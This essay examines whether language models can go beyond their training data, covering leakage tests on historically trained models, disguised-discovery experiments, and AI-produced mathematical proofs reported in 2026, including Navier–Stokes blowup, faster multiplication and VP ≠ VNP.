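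Researchers look for leaks by measuring a model's surprise at descriptions of events after its cutoff. In a test of Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces a model called TypewriterLM, applied a similar test to several historical models using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise for events around each model's cutoff. The test also includes direct questions, because a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A correct answer about an earlier event doesn't prove that the training collection is free of leaks, since the model may have learned it from a modern history book.

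A rise in surprise at later events is weaker evidence of a clean training cutoff than it looks. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of models trained on classical Chinese, tested models on histories compiled after 1840 that describe events before and after that date. Compared with modern models, models trained on older text became more surprised by later years whether or not their training text ended in 1840. One of these models had been trained on a collection that included a history used in the test, yet its rise was 1.09, the same as for one of the study's own models. So a model can look surprised by text it has already read. Average surprise across events is also a poor measure of leaks on a single topic, which are what matter in a test on relativity.

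Later text that leaks into the training data can only help a model, so leaks cast doubt on its successes far more than on its failures. Hla's model failed most of its physics tests even with whatever later text had leaked in. If it had succeeded, someone would have had to search its 22 billion training tokens for the answer to rule out a leak.

### Disguising the discovery

Researchers can't remove relativity from the training of a full-sized modern model, but they can try to stop the model from recognising the subject. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind with gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters.

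In each of five episodes, the model saw two explanations and had to pick the reinterpretation, the one that changes how scientists understand the existing description. Guessing would be right half the time. In the relativity episode, Hendrik Lorentz had kept the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and added effects that made it undetectable. Einstein reinterpreted similar equations without the ether. Three episodes were historical, and the researchers constructed the other two as controls. The model judged each episode twelve times with the real names, twelve times with every name replaced, and twelve times with the names replaced and without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

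| Episode | Real names | Renamed | Renamed, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The study concludes that on these episodes the model behaves as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations. The model still did well on relativity after the renaming because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) is famous enough to recognise whatever the letters stand for. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 17 of 48 renamed trials, or 35%.

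The constructed cases are a problem for this conclusion. They have no history for the model to remember, so lost memories can't explain why renaming lowered its accuracy on them from 20 out of 24 to 6 out of 24. Renaming also removed the meaning of names such as "velocity" and "dust", which helps anyone reason about a problem. The lower score is worse than coin tosses would usually get, so something in the renamed versions seems to have pushed the model towards the wrong choice. A physicist might also find the renamed versions confusing, but the experiment didn't include any people. The study makes no claim beyond these five episodes, and choosing between two finished explanations is much easier than thinking of one.

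*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their field and asks models to reconstruct the solutions. Words still have their ordinary meanings, and the model must produce an idea instead of choosing one. *GIANTS*, from 2026, also asks models to reconstruct published ideas.

Whoever writes such a puzzle knows the answer, though, and can easily give it away. Suppose a puzzle describes a pipe whose lining keeps wearing away, says that everyone blames the acid flowing through it, and asks what else might be responsible. Even without the word "ulcer", the wording reveals that acid is the wrong answer, which in the early 1980s was most of the discovery. A useful control would be a second set of puzzles in which the accepted explanation was right. A model that rejects the accepted explanation in both sets is only responding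 to how the question is worded. A model might also recognise the story by its structure, as gpt-oss-20b presumably recognised relativity by its algebra.

Uzunoglu and colleagues could test current open models on materials newer than the models' training data, without having to disguise the discoveries. This avoids the problems of old type, missing text and tiny models, and it supplies thousands of test cases instead of one. Some leaks are still possible, because a material can appear in a paper before anyone adds it to a database. The bigger limitation is that most recent discoveries are modest. A new formula for a compound is a much smaller advance than a new theory of matter, and testers can't count on a major discovery happening soon after a model's training cutoff.

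Invented data can contain a grand law without any risk of leaks. 张 describes an experiment from July 2026 in which Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues gave an AI model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that obey Newton's laws. They hoped it would find the law of gravitation. It learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law for each system. The model had no single explanation for all the systems, and providing one was what made Newton's law an important discovery. However, this was a specialised model, and a language model that can write and test equations might approach the problem differently.

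### What a success or a failure would prove

If a model trained only on text from before December 1907 produced the equivalence principle and developed it into general relativity, with no hints or leaks, the result would refute the strongest versions of the confinement claim and Zahavy's argument. The model could make many attempts, provided that it also recognised the right one. If a physicist had to read 10,000 of its theories to find the right one, the test would show only that the model can generate the idea. The physicist would have judged which idea to pursue, which Shalyt and colleagues consider the harder part.

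The existing failures are much weaker evidence than a success would be. A model with three billion parameters that can't fit a research paper into its memory would probably fail to derive relativity even if it had read about it. Researchers can easily check this by training a model of the same size on modern physics books and asking it to work through the same argument. If that model also fails, the failure comes from general weakness and isn't evidence about whether models can reason beyond their training distribution. Talkie's makers have already built such a model, so they could run this check for each later invention before asking Talkie to anticipate it.

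People would fail most of these tests too. Every physicist of 1911 could read what Hassabis's model would read, but only one of them found general relativity. Two other experts, Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström, published incorrect theories of gravity in 1912 and 1913. A model that proposed Nordström's theory would fail the Einstein Test while doing better than nearly everyone at the time. Researchers can't run the test on people now, because anyone with enough training in physics has heard of relativity.

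Some discoveries offer a fairer comparison. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace reached natural selection independently, and both said that Thomas Malthus's essay on population had helped them. When two people make the same discovery from similar reading, it was evidently within reach, so a model's failure to make it would be more informative. A fair comparison would also require the model to do about as much work as the person did. Einstein spent eight years on general relativity, which is far more work than a model does when it answers once, in three pages.

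Knowing the discovery can also bias the marking. A reader who knows about photons will notice "independent pulses" in a long transcript and overlook the many other remarks that led nowhere. Testers can reduce this bias by writing down in advance what counts as success and having people mark the answers without knowing which came from the model and which from physicists of the period.

Better still, they can ask for a number that nobody knew at the time. The bending of starlight would work better than Mercury's 43 arcseconds, which was already in astronomy books, so a model could adjust its theory to match it. In 1911 Einstein calculated that light passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds. His finished theory of 1915 gave 1.7, about twice as much, and astronomers first measured the effect in 1919. If a model trained only on text from 1911 or earlier derived the larger figure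 from its own equations, a marker could recognise the achievement without giving credit for near-misses.

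## What AI proofs of open problems show about novelty

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, wrote that language models had never done anything important, had proved no theorem that anyone cared about, and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in science. Wyeth accepted that models could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods, but thought they couldn't do original research. Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for counterexamples.

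They had few examples. One was a second-hand story about a chemist who got a working fix for a failed synthesis from a language model, then couldn't find the idea published anywhere. Another was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs. A few of those programs found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, a record at the time. One reader complained that people could argue against any example. Wyeth answered that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose.

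AI systems met that standard many times in 2026. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and related techniques led to solutions of other important problems within days. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* added ten results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade.

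For three of the four senses of "leaving the training distribution", it is easy to tell whether these proofs qualify. Nobody had written them before, so they were absent from the training data. They were within the models' support, as nearly every text is. They also followed the ordinary rules of mathematics, so none was a changed-rule task. It is much harder to tell whether their central ideas were improbable given what people had already written and what the researchers put in the prompts.

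### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof that smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth, or that they can "blow up" by reaching infinite speed in finite time. The rules allow a smooth outside force to drive the blowup. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of such a blowup, checked in the proof-checking language Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof. According to Live Science, they took 88 hours.

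OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts at rest. It begins to spiral in towards an axis and flow out along it, and the spinning core gets narrower and faster. If τ is the time left before the blowup, then

- the core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2),
- its height shrinks like τ^(1/2 − h),
- its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h),

where h is a fixed number between 0 and 0.01. When the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the speed rises roughly a hundredfold. The kinetic energy still falls, because it depends on volume times speed squared:

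τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)

It is easy to make a flow like this satisfy the equations by defining the outside force as whatever makes them balance. Keeping that force smooth is difficult. In a ring around the core, the vortex would require a force that becomes infinite. The proof therefore adds small, rapid ripples, which the vortex amplifies. The momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the force.

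Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent several years using the idea that a large flow can amplify small ripples. They constructed blowups in stages, each adding finer ripples to the previous solution. On 7 September Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published AI-assisted proofs that extended this method to smooth forces for three related equations. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the method would probably extend to Navier–Stokes too. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, credits the basic strategy to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

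It is unclear how much OpenAI's proof owes to this work. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt on the problem after information about the pair's progress had reached the company. He had not yet seen OpenAI's proof, and said he did not know what its model had done or whether it had used their data. According to Live Science, OpenAI says it never saw the work, and that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. But it also says it began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with the pair. Even a rumour like that is useful, because it suggests the problem can be solved.

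OpenAI's account of earlier research doesn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, but it does cite studies of how a background flow amplifies waves, and earlier constructions that use oscillations to produce a required stress. The proof also has an important difference from the Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa method, in which the ripples hardly affect the larger flow, as Tao (2026) explained on social media. OpenAI's proof depends on the ripples' effect on the larger flow to cancel the infinite force.

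The proof therefore looks like a new combination of known tools. How unlikely the model was to find this combination depends on how much the researchers had told it. If someone suggested looking for a blowup with an outside force, which few people were trying, that suggestion supplied one of the less likely steps.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that it follows one of the paths experts expected. The plan was already known but very hard to carry out. The proof computes an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

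### Multiplication below the accepted limit

Most experts expected Navier–Stokes to blow up, but few expected a faster way to multiply.

At school, multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Mathematicians long believed that no method could be faster, until a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one in 1960, a story told by Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n steps, which experts widely believed to be the limit. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, devised by one of its models, that needs only about

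n × (log n)^(1 − ε), with ε = 2^(−182)

Harvey (2026) remarks in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of the results OpenAI released that day "were at least supposed to be true", unlike the multiplication result.

For numbers with a trillion digits, the formula saves less than one part in 10⁵⁴, and the algorithm's overheads would far outweigh that saving. Harvey still considers the theoretical advance enormous, because any positive power of log n eventually outgrows all the earlier improvements since 1971.

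The programmer Vitalik Buterin, writing as vitalik.eth (2026), in *What AI math is like*, explains where the saving comes from:

1. Multiplying 12 by 34 means adding up products of digits: 3 hundreds, 4 + 6 = 10 tens and 8 units, which make 408. For long numbers, a Fourier transform turns the digits into a form in which one multiplication per position replaces all the cross-products.
2. Fifteen values fit into a 3-by-5 grid. Transforming each row and then each column gives the Fourier transform of the whole list. The same works in more dimensions for any product of different primes.
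3. Existing methods, such as Rader's algorithm, break each of these smaller transforms into simple operations on pairs of values.
4. The new algorithm works along all the dimensions at once, so that many of the pair operations line up. Together they form another standard operation, the Walsh transform.
5. It then processes a huge batch of Walsh transforms slightly faster than it could one at a time. It starts them at different stages and uses additions and subtractions to swap partly finished ones, with the aim of skipping some steps.

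The grid, Rader's algorithm and the Walsh transform are all decades old, and Harvey says the work builds directly on the 2021 algorithm. The way it lines up and batches the operations seems to be new. So this is again mostly a new combination of known methods, though Harvey also credits the model with "brilliant ideas".

The result is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat the majority opinion in their sources. But nobody had proved that n log n was the limit, and a system told to look for a faster algorithm can do so without any assumption that one exists. Karatsuba also faced an unproved limit and didn't need to decide beforehand whether it could be beaten.

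Expert opinion was also wrong about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n raised to some exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best exponent was 2. On 24 November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. In the same release, OpenAI proved that a Fourier transform of n values needs about n × √(log n) operations in the standard theoretical model. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof of the Fourier result.

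### Proofs that few people understand yet

For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of a huge number of products, but the determinant has a shortcut that computes it in a reasonable number of steps. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut using only additions and multiplications. This conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem.

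On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later that day. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explain that Anthropic's proof sets a minimum number of operations that grows like

2^((log n)^(4/3)) = n^((log n)^(1/3))

If we ignore constants and take logarithms to base 2, this is n³ when n is 2²⁷ and n¹⁰ when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The exponent grows without limit, so no fixed power of n is enough.

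The two proofs appear to use similar techniques. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says that both carry out some kind of difficult "compression" and then finish with diagonalisation. Diagonalisation goes back to Georg Cantor in the nineteenth century. It builds an object that differs from the first item on a list in one place, from the second item in another place, and so on, so it can't be on the list. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, an elaborate programme that human researchers developed with this question in mind.

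The ending therefore uses an old method in a new setting, and any new concept is probably in the compression step. Aaronson had understood only a little of the proofs when he wrote this, so it is too early to say how new that step is. If the two companies' systems worked independently, the similarity suggests that anyone with similar knowledge and enough computing power could have found the idea, much as Darwin and Wallace both found natural selection.

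Still less is known about the ideas behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 Alpöge used internal Anthropic models to prove a generalised version. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Tao reports that, on a very early analysis, the proof seems to draw on modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a vast network of links between number theory and other fields. If so, it would combine existing theories on an extraordinary scale. But Lean only checks that the proof is correct, so people will have to extract the strategy before anyone can say whether it contains a new concept.

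### New curves from an old technique

The equation y² = x³ − 2 defines an *elliptic curve*. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another exact solution in fractions. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many more. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate infinite families like this, and this curve has rank 1.

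Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Epoch AI, a research organisation, includes the problem in a collection of open problems for which a program can verify any proposed answer.

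The new curves came from applying a known method to the problem it was designed for. Both these records and the multiplication algorithm extend what mathematicians know, but the records count for much less by Wyeth's original standard of conceptual knowledge.

### A candidate for a new concept

Of the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is perhaps the most likely to contain a new concept. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is intractable. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction.

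A code here is a redundant way of writing information, so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Earlier attempts relied on known codes such as the "long code" and the "short code", and Moshkovitz said the code in this proof was neither. She gave this first impression on the day the paper was released, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She still suspected a proof using a more natural code might exist.

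If her impression is right, the model made a new mathematical object because the proof needed one, which goes beyond joining two known methods. One could still call this exploration of an unusual part of the space of codes, but that description would also fit most human inventions in the field.

### Refutation or successful search

These results refute the confinement claim if "probable" means "what the training text would lead most readers to expect". The multiplication algorithm, the matrix exponent of 9/4 and the new code were all contrary to expectations. People also didn't have to supply the ideas. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. In a passage Aaronson quotes, they write that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas with minimal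 human intellectual intervention.

The other half of the claim, that models only recombine what they have read, is harder to refute, because every proof recombines known symbols and rules if the pieces are small enough. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) joke that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well.

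A more cautious reading is that search succeeded on questions people had already posed. The Clay Mathematics Institute stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, OpenAI ran thousands of agents on it, and Lean could reject their mistakes. This is sharpening and search on a huge scale, with an unusually good checker. A list of solved problems also leaves out how many the same systems failed to solve.

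But a checker can only select from what the model proposes. OpenAI says that its agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If each attempt at a decisive idea took 10,000 tokens, that was enough for 13 million attempts. If the idea had a one in ten million chance of appearing in each attempt, the agents would have had about a 73% chance of finding it. At one in a billion, they would have had only a 1.3% chance. The agents exchanged messages and built on earlier results, so their real attempts were not independent. Still, the calculation shows that even this much computing can't make up for a model that almost never produces a useful idea. At each stage, the models must have given the right next step a reasonable probability.

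The successes of the 2026 systems do not refute the weaker argument about next-token prediction, because it concerns only models that imitate text and get few attempts. Those systems had extensive post-training and made a very large number of attempts. Their success shows, however, that the argument is a poor guide to what AI can achieve in mathematics.

It also matters less than it first seems that people chose the questions, because human mathematicians usually become famous for answering other people's questions too. Andrew Wiles, for example, is famous for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which he didn't invent. But the proofs don't show whether AI can find a question or a framework worth having, and they don't test abduction in physics, where the axioms themselves are in doubt.

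### Theorems and understanding

Months before the Navier–Stokes proof, David Bessis (2026) argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that proving theorems is the wrong measure of mathematical creativity. Bessis is a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company. One of his examples is Theorem 0.5 from an old preprint of his. The theorem was straightforward to state, and its proof took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that "something like Theorem 0.5" should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

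Bessis later used one of those definitions to prove a well-known conjecture. The proof made his reputation, but he thinks the definitions were the better work. He complains that mathematicians give no credit for definitions and reserve the best jobs for people who prove the hardest theorems. If he is right, AI could excel at the work the profession rewards without doing the most creative part of mathematics.

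His story is also a reason not to dismiss the proofs, because his definition turned out to be what the conjecture needed. A hard proof can therefore be evidence of a good new concept. The test is whether other people can use the concept afterwards. The unit-distance result did well on that test, since related techniques solved other problems within days. It is too early to judge the code in the Unique Games proof.

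Tao also treats solving a famous problem as only a proxy for gaining insight. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) similarly distinguishes working through a checklist of major problems from open-ended progress that depends on human purposes and experience.

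The missing understanding may be partly a human limitation. After two weeks of hard work, Harvey understood only a small fraction of the multiplication paper. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, seemed to grasp the whole paper in minutes and correctly answered detailed technical questions about it. Harvey thinks "understand" is the right word because he would judge a human colleague the same way. Being able to explain a framework doesn't show that a model could have invented one, but other models can use a proof's ideas even if people don't understand it.

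### Judging ideas without a checker

Research rarely has an automatic checker like Lean. Someone also has to decide which projects are worth starting before there is any result to check, and models have been much less impressive at this. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton tested this judgment with *TASTE*, in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. The researchers estimated that humans would agree on 77%.

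On 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 correct choices. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and 60% was the best score among several models, so it is weak evidence of any ability. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored close to chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The same model supplied the main ideas for the network algorithm.

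The test is small and covers a single field. Its labels record experts' opinions, not which projects succeeded, so a model with unusual but good judgement could score badly. The models must have some judgement in mathematics, because an agent has to choose which half-finished argument to develop long before Lean can check the complete proof.

The difference may come from training. A program can reward a model for thousands of correct proofs a day, and each one gives the model some practice telling a promising step from a dead end. For a research proposal, the equivalent feedback may take years, and even then experts may disagree about whether the project was worth doing.
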